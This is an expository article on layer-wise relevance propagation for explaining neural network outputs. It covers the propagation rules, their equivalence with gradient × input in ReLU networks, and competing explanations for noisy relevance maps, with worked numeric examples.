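# Gradient noise and unreliable relevance maps in layer-wise relevance propagation

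## Relevance maps, gradients and the rules of LRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It takes the network's score for one answer, say "rooster" for a photograph, and divides it among the photograph's pixels, working backwards through the network one layer at a time. The result is an attribution map, also called a relevance map or heatmap, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the chosen output. Positive scores mark evidence for the answer, and negative scores mark evidence against it. In deep networks these maps can be erratic, with neighbouring pixels getting very different scores for no visible reason. Much of this problem comes from the gradient, because the simplest version of LRP gives the same scores as a formula based directly on the gradient.

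### What a map is for

Samek, Arras and colleagues illustrate the method on the rooster in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. A convolutional network (one whose layers slide small filters across the image) classified the picture correctly, and LRP placed the highest scores on the bird's head and comb, which is reassuring. The same chapter recalls a competition-winning model that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright tag. Such a model can still score well if the test pictures carry the tag too, but a map with most of its relevance on the tag might expose the problem.

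In text, the features are words. Samek and colleagues trained a network to answer questions about images in CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of rendered geometric shapes, by choosing from 28 possible answers. The network represents each word as 32 numbers, so LRP produces 32 scores per word, which the researchers summed. They then counted how often each word ranked among the three most relevant in a validation question. For questions about an object's colour, "color" ranked in the top three 11,858 times, followed by "what" at 6,392. For counting questions, the most frequent top-three words were "what", "how" and "many".

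These results look sensible, but that judgment depends as much on the reader's expectations as on the network. Users need a map to be faithful, meaning that its scores predict how the output changes when the features change. A common check is to mask the high-scoring features and record how the output responds.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. It multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and in many networks then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A logit is the network's raw score for a class, before the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of an output with respect to the inputs, which measure how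 fast the output changes as each input changes.

It is tempting to use the gradient itself as the map. A linear model shows why this answers a different question. Let

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b,$$

with weights 2, −1 and 3, inputs 1, 4 and 0, and no bias. The output is 2 − 4 + 0 = −2. The gradient is just the list of weights, so the third feature has the largest sensitivity of the three. Yet its value is zero and it added nothing to the output. The second feature, with the smallest weight, pulled the output down by 4 and decided its sign. Sensitivity is also the same for every input one could feed to this model, whereas the contributions $w_i x_i$ depend on the input at hand and add up to the output (apart from the bias).

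The difference is also visible in images. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compared the two kinds of map on a picture of a scooter. Sensitivity was high on stretches of empty street, because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the "scooter" score. But the street as it stood was hardly evidence for a scooter, and the LRP map left it mostly blank.

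For a network that is not linear, the obvious generalisation of $w_i x_i$ is to put the partial derivative in place of the weight:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

This is gradient × input. On a linear model it returns exactly the contributions above, but it is not guaranteed to do so on other functions. Samek and colleagues use $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$ as an example of a function whose two inputs matter only jointly. Each input gets the score $xy$, so the scores add up to twice the output. The formula treats the function as linear, with the slope it has at this point, so the resulting error depends on how quickly the slope changes nearby.

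### The backward pass

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They wanted a method that could show, for each image, which pixels had led an already trained classifier to answer "cat" or "no cat". The paper covers neural networks and an older family of image classifiers, "Bag of Words" models, which describe a picture by counting typical local patterns.

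Bach and colleagues rejected the gradient at the input as an explanation. They argued that the slope of $f$ at a point has no direct relationship to the value of $f$ there, and may lead towards a nearby peak instead of the decision boundary, where $f = 0$ and the classifier is undecided. One alternative is to use a Taylor expansion, a linear approximation of the function, around a point on that boundary. This requires finding a suitable boundary point for every image, and the nearest one may look identical to the original, in which case comparing the two explains nothing. LRP avoids this search by working layer by layer.

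LRP first runs the network on the input and stores all activations. It sets the relevance of the output neuron to that neuron's value, normally the logit of the class being explained. It then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it. If a neuron fed several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares from all of them. In the small network that Bach and colleagues draw, input neuron 3 feeds hidden neurons 5 and 6, so its relevance is the share from 5 plus the share from 6. LRP repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels or words.

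The central requirement is conservation: relevance sums to the same total in every layer. Writing $R_j^{(l)}$ for the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $l$,

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

This holds automatically if every neuron passes on exactly the relevance it receives. In practice it holds approximately, because each neuron's bias absorbs some of the relevance, and the bias is not an input feature.

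A relevance map can satisfy conservation and still be quite wrong about individual features. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that distributes the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the linear example above, that rule would give the three features −0.67, −1.33 and 0. These values still sum to −2, but the first feature, which had pushed the output up by 2, now appears as evidence against it. Dividing the relevance equally among all inputs would also conserve the total. This is why the 2015 paper defines LRP as a set of constraints that different rules can satisfy.

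The practical advantage of the backward pass is that it takes little computation. The direct way to learn what a pixel contributes is to remove it, run the network again and see how the output changes. According to Samek and colleagues, VGG-16, a standard image network, has 138 million weights and needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to process one image of 224 × 224 pixels. Removing the pixels one at a time would take 50,176 further runs and nearly 800 trillion operations for a single map. Removing larger patches takes less computation but gives a coarser map. LRP needs about as much computation as one backward pass, and on a graphics processor it can produce hundreds of maps per second. In the CLEVR experiment, the researchers computed removal scores for the words of the questions, where there are few features, but not for the images, because that would have taken too much computation.

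LRP needs access to the inside of the network and a rule for each kind of operation it contains. The bookkeeping is similar to that of ordinary gradient computation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version of LRP meant to work across architectures. This version sends relevance along the same graph of operations that software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow records to compute gradients.

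### Four propagation rules

The rules differ only in how a neuron divides its relevance. Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ the weight from $j$ to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ the contribution of $j$ to $k$. The bias counts as an extra neuron, $j = 0$, with activation 1, so $z_k = \sum_{j} z_{jk}$ is the total input to neuron $k$ before its ReLU. A superscript + sets negative numbers to zero, and a superscript − sets positive numbers to zero.

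LRP-0, the basic rule, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}} \, R_k.$$

If the neuron's sum is positive, an input that raised it gets a share with the same sign as $R_k$, and an input that lowered it gets a share with the opposite sign. When large positive and negative contributions nearly sum to zero (cancellation), the denominator is close to zero, and the shares can be arbitrarily large in magnitude for a given $R_k$.

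LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign of $z_k$, so that it can never reach zero:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_k)} \, R_k.$$

The ε term shrinks all relevance shares from neuron $k$ by the same factor, and they shrink most when $z_k$ is close to zero. The lost relevance is not redistributed, so conservation no longer holds exactly. With a very large ε, almost no relevance would reach the input.

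LRP-γ, a later addition from 2019, increases every positive weight by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ before making the division:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)} \, R_k.$$

The total stays the same (again apart from the bias), but positive contributions now have more weight in it. When γ = 0, the rule is LRP-0. The formula assumes that activations are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. Preprocessed pixel values can be negative, and a positive weight on a negative input gives a negative contribution, so the first layer usually needs its own rule.

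LRP-β splits the positive and the negative contributions into two separate pots:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( (1+\beta) \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} - \beta \, \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

The positive contributors share $(1+\beta)R_k$ and the negative contributors share $-\beta R_k$; these shares sum to $R_k$. Since neither denominator mixes signs, cancellation cannot make either one small. Much of the literature calls this the αβ-rule and writes α for $1 + \beta$; *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the version with β = 1 LRP-α₂β₁. The 2015 paper has a plus sign between the two terms and requires α + β = 1, so its β is the negative of the one here.

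A single neuron can illustrate the four rules. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −4 to an output neuron without bias, so its value and relevance are both 1.

| Rule | First input (3) | Second input (2) | Third input (−4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1 |
| LRP-β, β = 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |
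| LRP-β, β = 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The value ε = 1 is far too large for a neuron of this size and is used only to make the effect visible. The ratio between the first two inputs is 3 to 2 in every row. The rows differ in how much of the negative evidence remains and in how large the scores are compared with the total they are supposed to explain.

The last row is a common special case, β = 0, in which the second term of LRP-β vanishes and only positive contributions count. LRP-γ approaches the same result as γ grows, provided the activations are not negative, because the boosted positive weights dominate the fraction. At γ = 100 the three scores are already 0.605, 0.403 and −0.008. Increasing γ from 0 therefore moves the rule from LRP-0 towards counting only positive contributions.

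None of the formulas guarantees that an irrelevant feature scores zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, notes that under certain LRP rules a feature with no influence on the output can still receive relevance. This can happen with β = 0, for example, when a feature reaches the output by two routes that cancel exactly, because the rule propagates relevance only along the positive route.

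A user can also apply different rules to different layers. For the rooster, Samek and colleagues used LRP-ε in the last two layers, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer, and LRP-β with β = 0 in the earlier convolutional layers.

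## How the basic LRP rule reproduces gradient × input

LRP-0 tends to produce noisy maps in deep networks, and the usual explanation is that the noise comes from the gradients. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives every input feature the same score as gradient × input, and the gradients of deep networks vary sharply between nearby inputs while the output hardly changes.

Samek and colleagues draw this conclusion and advise keeping LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a convolutional network. In *AttnLRP*, a paper on LRP for transformers, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of gradient × input. The argument assumes that multiplying by the input leaves the noise in place. This is generally true, because the multiplication rescales each pixel separately and does not average across pixels. For example, two neighbouring pixels with the same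 value of 0.8 and partial derivatives of 3 and −3 get scores of 2.4 and −2.4. Multiplication removes the noise only where the input is zero, and there it also removes any real signal.

### The proof

The claim to prove is that under LRP-0 every neuron $j$, in every layer, has relevance

$$R_j = a_j \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

For an input feature, the activation $a_i$ is $x_i$, so the formula becomes gradient × input. The proof is by induction from the output down.

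LRP sets the relevance of the output neuron to $f(x)$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds there. Now suppose it holds for all neurons $k$ in some layer. Inserting $R_k = a_k \, \partial f / \partial a_k$ into the LRP-0 rule gives, for a neuron $j$ in the layer below,

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} \, a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \sum_k w_{jk} \, \frac{a_k}{z_k} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}.$$

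The ratio $a_k / z_k$ is the neuron's activation divided by its total input. It is 1 when the ReLU is on, since then $a_k = z_k$, and 0 when it is off, so it equals the slope of the ReLU. (The output neuron is a logit without a ReLU, so its ratio and slope are both 1.) With the slope in place of the ratio, the sum on the right is the chain rule for $\partial f / \partial a_j$. The claim therefore holds one layer further down, and repeating the step takes it to the input.

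Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues published this equivalence in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), a year after LRP appeared. They followed relevance through two consecutive layers and observed that the middle neuron's activation appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves a product of weights, which is the gradient along that route. They also checked max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several activations. LRP sends all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation, which is also the only one with a non-zero gradient.

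The induction above follows *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues also credit Kindermans and colleagues with a 2016 proof. Their version covers any activation function $\sigma$. When ε is small enough to neglect, LRP-ε equals the input times a modified gradient, in which $\sigma(z)/z$ replaces the slope $\sigma'(z)$ at every neuron. This makes the rule easy to program, since overriding the slope in standard software takes only a few lines of code. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same equivalence for ReLU networks from Taylor expansions. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) accordingly classes the basic rule as a gradient-based method.

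The proof also shows that small denominators do not cause the noise, contrary to a common impression. For a given $R_k$, the shares under LRP-0 grow without limit as $z_k$ approaches zero. But in a full backward pass, $R_k$ is proportional to $a_k$, which equals $z_k$ for an active neuron, so $R_k$ shrinks at the same rate as $z_k$. Dividing by a small number can still cause rounding errors. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that computing gradient × input directly avoids this problem because the calculation contains no fraction. The map is otherwise the same and still contains the noise.

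### When the equality fails

The proof requires $\sigma(z)/z$ to equal the slope of $\sigma$ at $z$. Shrikumar and colleagues state the condition as piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad, because each piece must also lie on a line through the origin. ReLU and leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative inputs) both qualify. A piecewise linear function that rises to 1 and then stays there does not, because at $z = 4$ its slope is 0 but $\sigma(z)/z$ is 0.25.

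With tanh, an S-shaped function through the origin, the LRP and gradient × input maps differ. At $z = 2$, for example, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio of output to input is 0.48. LRP remains well behaved because this ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, so it can never exceed 1. The sigmoid is more troublesome because its value at zero is 0.5, which makes the ratio very large for inputs near zero. At $z = 0.01$ its slope is 0.25, while the ratio is about 50. An LRP map that differs from gradient × input is therefore not necessarily better. Ancona and colleagues compared networks with different activation functions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that with sigmoid or softplus (a smooth function that is also above zero at the origin) the LRP-ε scores were concentrated on a few features and made little sense. They suspect that the large ratio near zero is the cause.

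The denominator must also include the bias. If a neuron has contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of −2, its output is 1. LRP-0 gives the two inputs 2 and 1, the same as gradient × input, and assigns −2 to the bias. Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives the inputs 0.67 and 0.33, which sum to the output but no longer equal gradient × input.

The match also requires applying LRP-0 in every layer and starting from the logit. A final sigmoid would break the match, so Shrikumar and colleagues explain the sigmoid's input. Average pooling is linear and preserves the match. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, is also linear after training, and users normally merge it into the neighbouring layer before running LRP. The proof does not cover products of two activations, which occur in the gates of recurrent networks and in the attention layers of transformers, where the softmax can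 add further instabilities.

Many image classifiers satisfy the conditions. On Inception V3, a deep convolutional network, Ancona and colleagues compared gradient × input, LRP-ε and two related methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. All four predicted the sign of a contribution poorly, and their maps contained high-frequency noise. This fits the argument only loosely, because Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a range of inputs and DeepLIFT replaces each slope with an average slope. Equality with the plain gradient therefore cannot fully explain their noise.

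LRP-0 also inherits other weaknesses of the gradient. A ReLU that is off has zero slope, so the inputs that switched it off receive no relevance through it. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In their example, gradient × input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns by comparing each activation with a reference value. LRP-0 would have missed GATA too, because the hidden layers used a variant of leaky ReLU, for which LRP-0 gives the same result as gradient × input.

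### Cancellation in a single neuron

The scores can get large while their total stays the same. For example, suppose a hidden neuron without bias receives two contributions, +5 and −4.9. Its activation is 0.1, and suppose its relevance is also 0.1.

| Rule | First input (+5) | Second input (−4.9) | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | −4.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | 2.5 | −2.45 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
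| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 0.463 | −0.363 | 0.1 | 0.826 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.196 | −0.096 | 0.1 | 0.292 |
| LRP-β, β = 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| LRP-β, β = 0 (the limit of LRP-γ for large γ) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

LRP-0 satisfies conservation exactly here, yet the absolute scores add up to 99 times the relevance being distributed. Conservation fixes only the sum of the signed scores, so scores of 5,000 and −4,999.9 would also satisfy it.

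The large scores in this neuron accurately reflect two large contributions, so their size alone is not noise. The problem appears when the input changes slightly. If the first contribution falls from 5 to 4.89, the sum becomes −0.01 and the ReLU outputs zero. The neuron's activation has changed by only 0.1, but the LRP-0 scores jump from 5 and −4.9 to zero. With γ = 1, the scores also go to zero, but from 0.196 and −0.096, so they change by about as much as the activation. LRP-γ achieves this by altering the balance between the two inputs, which does not necessarily give a better explanation.

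Cancellation can also compound from layer to layer. Suppose the two inputs are themselves neurons, with activations of 5 and 4.9 that each result from a similar cancellation. The first receives contributions of 250 and −245, and the second receives 245 and −240.1. The second neuron has negative relevance, so LRP-0 reverses the signs of its shares. The four scores are 250, −245, −245 and 240.1. They still sum to 0.1, but each layer has multiplied the sum of absolute values by 99, bringing it to 980.1.

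This happens only if the four contributions come from four different neurons. If both neurons have the same two inputs, the shares add up to 250 − 245 = 5 for one input and −245 + 240.1 = −4.9 for the other, so the absolute total is again 9.9. The amount that cancellation compounds in a real network therefore depends on how its routes diverge and merge.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, describe the same effect with matrices. They write each layer's backward step as a matrix in which each column contains the shares that one neuron passes down. With a conserving rule, every column sums to 1. This also holds for a product of such matrices, so the total stays the same through any number of layers. A share can exceed 1 only if another entry in its column is negative, as in the column (50, −49) for the neuron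 above.

LRP-β limits the entries directly, because a neuron passes down at most $1 + 2\beta$ times its own relevance in absolute value, whatever its weights. The total absolute relevance can therefore at most triple at each layer with β = 1, and cannot grow with β = 0. Binder and colleagues derive bounds on the scores that depend only on β and the number of layers. Their corresponding bound for the gradient contains the product of the weight norms (a measure of the overall size of a layer's weights) across all layers. These are worst-case limits and don't show how large the scores usually are.

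### What ε does

LRP-ε can be written in the same form as the proof above. For an active neuron, the only change is that the slope of the ReLU, which was 1, becomes

$$\frac{z_k}{z_k + \varepsilon}.$$

*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) similarly expresses the LRP-ε map as a modified gradient multiplied by the input. It uses this formulation to explain why LRP-ε performed better than LRP-0 when training also optimises the maps.

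If ε is tiny, the factor is very close to 1 for almost every active neuron. With ε = 0.000001, the neuron in the table gets scores of 4.99995 and −4.89995. The map is therefore nearly identical to gradient × input and keeps almost all of the gradient's noise.

A larger ε makes the switch gradual. With ε = 0.1, the first score is 2.5 when the neuron's activation is 0.1 and about 0.45 when it is 0.01. The score falls smoothly to zero, whereas LRP-0 would have kept it near 4.9 until the ReLU switched off. Samek and colleagues also explain the improvement using Taylor expansions. LRP-0 corresponds to an expansion that compares the neuron's inputs with zero, which is usually far from any realistic activation pattern. LRP-ε moves the reference point closer to the actual input. In this example, with ε = 0.1, the reference is half of each input's value.

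Adding ε to the denominator loses some relevance at each layer, and the losses compound. Along a path of ten neurons whose activations all equal ε, each neuron passes on half the relevance it receives, so only about 0.1% remains.

The effect of ε depends on the size of $z_k$ relative to ε, not on how much the contributions cancel. Multiplying both contributions in the table by 100 leaves the degree of cancellation unchanged, but $z_k$ becomes 10 and the factor becomes 0.99, so LRP-ε barely changes this neuron's relevance. A neuron with a single contribution of 0.1 loses half its relevance, even though nothing cancels. A value of ε that works in one layer may therefore do nothing, or far too much, in another.

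The literature uses the name LRP-ε both when ε is negligible and when it is large enough to reduce noise, which explains some apparent contradictions. Ancona and colleagues assume a negligible ε when they equate LRP-ε with gradient × input. *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models* (2024) calls the rule LRP-0 when ε serves only numerical stability, and LRP-ε when it is meant to reduce noise. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) falls between these cases. It applies ε = 0.1 at every layer of a ReLU network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of chaotic equations, and describes the resulting scores as similar to gradient × input but more smoothly distributed.

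## What gradient noise is and what causes it

Gradient noise is variation in the input gradient, between nearby inputs or neighbouring features, without a comparable change in the output. LRP-0 carries this noise into the relevance map, and so does LRP-ε when ε is very small. Researchers broadly agree that the gradients of deep image classifiers look noisy, but they disagree about the cause and about whether the erratic part of the gradient is meaningless.

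### A correct gradient that predicts masking badly

A function of one variable is enough to show the problem:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x).$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is almost the straight line $y = x$, since the sine term never moves the output by more than 0.01. But its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. At $x = 1$, gradient × input gives a score of about 6.62, while setting $x$ to 0 changes $f$ by only about 1.01. At $x = 1.003$, the score is about −5.75, although $f$ has only moved from 1.008 to 0.996. The feature and the effect of removing it have hardly changed, but its score has switched from strong evidence for the output to strong evidence against it.

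The gradient is correct at both points. For example, raising $x$ from 1 by 0.00001 raises $f$ by 0.000066, as the derivative predicts. But the slope changes sign within a few thousandths of a unit, and masking moves $x$ by a whole unit, so the slope can't predict the effect of masking.

A ripple of height $A$ and frequency $\omega$ changes the slope by as much as $A\omega$. Replacing the sine term with $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ would therefore bring the function ten times closer to a straight line but leave its gradient just as noisy.

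### Minibatch noise, rounding error and saturation

"Gradient noise" usually has a different meaning in work on training, where it refers to how the estimated gradient of the loss with respect to the weights varies between small random batches of examples. A relevance map uses the gradient of one output with respect to one input, with the weights fixed, so computing it twice gives the same map.

Rounding error is the difference between a computed number and the exact one. The scores of 6.62 and −5.75 would remain even with exact arithmetic, which has no rounding error.

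Saturation is closer to gradient noise, and the two are often listed together as defects of the gradient. A function saturates when it flattens out, so that a feature has a small slope even though it mattered a great deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 as the feature $x$ goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1. This score is far too low, but it is steady, since the slope at $x = 1.003$ is still 0.033. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) works through the extreme case, a ReLU that is off and has zero slope.

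### Instability and scatter

A map is unstable if a small change to the input changes the scores a lot. It is scattered if neighbouring pixels have very different scores.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured instability by adding random noise to an image and computing the distance between the maps before and after. On ResNet50, a common image classifier, the distance was 0.67 for the gradient and 0.42 for gradient × input. Part of this improvement may come from multiplying both gradients by nearly the same image. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, measured scatter with average total variation. They rescaled the absolute scores to a common range, summed the differences between horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels, and divided by the number of pixels.

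Scatter and instability can occur separately. A linear model whose weights alternate between 3 and −3 has a badly scattered gradient, but the gradient is the same for every input and every contribution is correct. If a network instead applies the sine function above to the average brightness of an image, all pixels have the same partial derivative. The gradient then looks perfectly smooth, but its sign can flip between two images that look identical.

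Scatter in a relevance map counts as noise only if the differences between the pixels' scores don't match differences in how the pixels affect the output. This is harder to check than the map's appearance, and much of the literature judges noise by appearance.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually moved an image towards a slightly perturbed copy and recorded the partial derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The derivatives changed considerably, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient, although the first and last images look the same to a person and the network classified every image along the way correctly. This example covers one pixel in one image, so it shows that such fluctuations exist but not how common they are.

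### Gradient shattering

The best-known theoretical account of gradient noise comes from research on training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) investigated why very deep networks are hard to train without skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer. So that they could plot the gradient as a curve, they built a network with one number as input, one as output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They gave it random weights and, without training it, computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

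With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so it had similar values at neighbouring inputs. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. This loss of correlation with depth is called gradient shattering. The derivative of a 50-layer residual network, which uses skip connections to add each layer's input to its output, fell between a random walk and white noise.

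Balduzzi and colleagues derived how fast the correlation falls. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that every ReLU on it is on. When the weights are random with mean zero, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. The derivation assumes that half the neurons in each layer are active for any one input, and a quarter are active for both inputs of a pair. Each layer then halves the correlation, and after $L$ layers it is

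$$\left(\frac{1/4}{1/2}\right)^L = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

In a residual network, the skip connection passes the gradient back for every input. With the standard scaling of random weights, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by $1 + 1$ and the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}$, where the first term comes from the skip connection and the second from the ReLU branch. The correlation after $L$ layers is therefore $(3/4)^L$. At 10 layers it is 0.056, compared with 0.001 for the plain network. At 24 layers it is 0.001, compared with 0.00000006 for the plain network.

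Batch normalisation slows the decay in residual networks much further, to roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales each layer's own contribution and is unrelated to LRP-β. For a 100-layer residual network, the theory predicts a typical correlation of 0.7 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 when $\beta = 1$.

ReLUs divide the input space into regions where the network is linear and its gradient is constant. At a boundary between regions, some ReLU switches on or off and the gradient jumps, but the output does not, because the ReLU function is continuous. In the network with one hidden layer, each neuron creates one boundary, and crossing it changes the slope by a single small weight, so the derivative looks like a random walk. In deep networks, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

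A small construction shows how this can happen. Let

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying $T$ to its own output folds the function again and doubles the number of straight pieces. After ten layers there are 1,024 pieces with slopes of 1,024 or −1,024, while the output still lies between 0 and 1. Now let a third neuron in each layer carry $x$ forward unchanged, and add one hundredth of the folded function to it at the end. The result never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope alternates between 11.24 and −9.24. Thirty ReLUs are thus enough to reproduce the behaviour of the sine example.

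Trained networks may not behave this way, because the theory describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The assumption about active neurons also depends on normalisation. Without normalisation, the neurons in layer 50 of a plain network were either always on or always off across the inputs, and such neurons create no boundaries between those inputs. The formula also cannot apply to inputs that are arbitrarily close, because two inputs in the same region have identical gradients however deep the network is.

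Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They compared the gradients for 256 random images and found that the gradients lost their common structure much faster with depth in networks without skip connections. This supports the theory but is weak evidence about relevance maps, because different photographs ought to have different explanations, so uncorrelated gradients are not necessarily a fault.

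Goh and colleagues connected this to relevance maps, suggesting that the scattered pixels may reflect how gradients in deep networks really behave. Binder and colleagues likewise cite earlier work as having shown that the noise increases with depth. More recently, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured scatter in the gradients of trained convolutional networks and found that depth made little difference. Skip connections had a slight effect, while batch normalisation generally increased the scatter a great deal. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Mehrpanah and colleagues measured scatter instead of correlation between inputs, and their standard networks had only three to five layers. But they make it risky to attribute every noisy map to network depth.

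### Sharp corners, smooth activations and saturation

Smilkov and colleagues proposed that much of the apparent noise is meaningless local variation in the derivatives. They noted that a ReLU network's gradient is generally not continuous, and that ordinary training does not encourage the derivatives to vary smoothly. If the corners of the ReLU are an important cause, rounding them off should produce cleaner gradients.

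Mehrpanah and colleagues tested this by training otherwise identical convolutional networks with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU with adjustable sharpness. They measured scatter by the average spatial frequency of the gradient map, which is high when scores change rapidly from pixel to pixel and is useful only for comparison. Scatter increased with sharpness on all the datasets they tried, with ten repetitions for each. On Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs, the measure was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for a smooth one. An LRP map of the ReLU network scored 0.394, about the same as the gradient map.

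This is good evidence that sharp activations add to the scatter in small convolutional networks. But the smooth networks were harder to train, so the researchers stopped training every network at a fixed accuracy. That accuracy was only 60% on Imagenette, so the comparison is between rather weak classifiers.

Corners cannot be the whole explanation, since the sine function has none. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The one with GELU, a smooth activation, was slightly more scattered than the one with ReLU (0.248 compared with 0.239). *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a method for stabilising maps that helped as much on networks with smooth activations as on those with ReLUs. This is indirect evidence against corners as the main source of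 instability, since one would expect them to make the ReLU networks benefit more. The same paper describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures, so an explanation limited to ReLU corners would miss most recent models.

Saturation is a weaker explanation for gradient noise. It would explain scores that are too low on important features, but not scores that change sign from one pixel to the next. It might still make a map look noisier, because if the scores on the object shrink, rescaling the colours makes small fluctuations in the background more visible. However, Integrated Gradients reduces saturation by averaging, and its maps on the Imagenette ReLU network scored 0.396, no better than the plain gradient.

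### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLUs

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that researchers were basing new methods on explanations for the noise that nobody had properly tested. They hypothesize that networks do not filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass. A pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if some path from it to the output passes through active neurons in every layer. If background features keep activating neurons in every layer, the background will receive a gradient even when it hardly affects the decision.

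The first experiment replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values. A network trained on these images reached about the same test accuracy as before, so the patch was useless for the task, but the gradient on it was clearly not zero. In a later comparison, where every image had the same patch, gradient × input also assigned the patch noticeable relevance.

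Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful. Their experiment shows that the gradient can highlight pixels that carry no information about the class, but not that the network ignores those pixels. If the patch is always the same, training does not need to remove the weights attached to it, because their effect is constant and the bias can compensate. Changing the patch might then change the output, in which case the gradient would correctly show the network's sensitivity to those pixels and mislead only about their relevance to the task.

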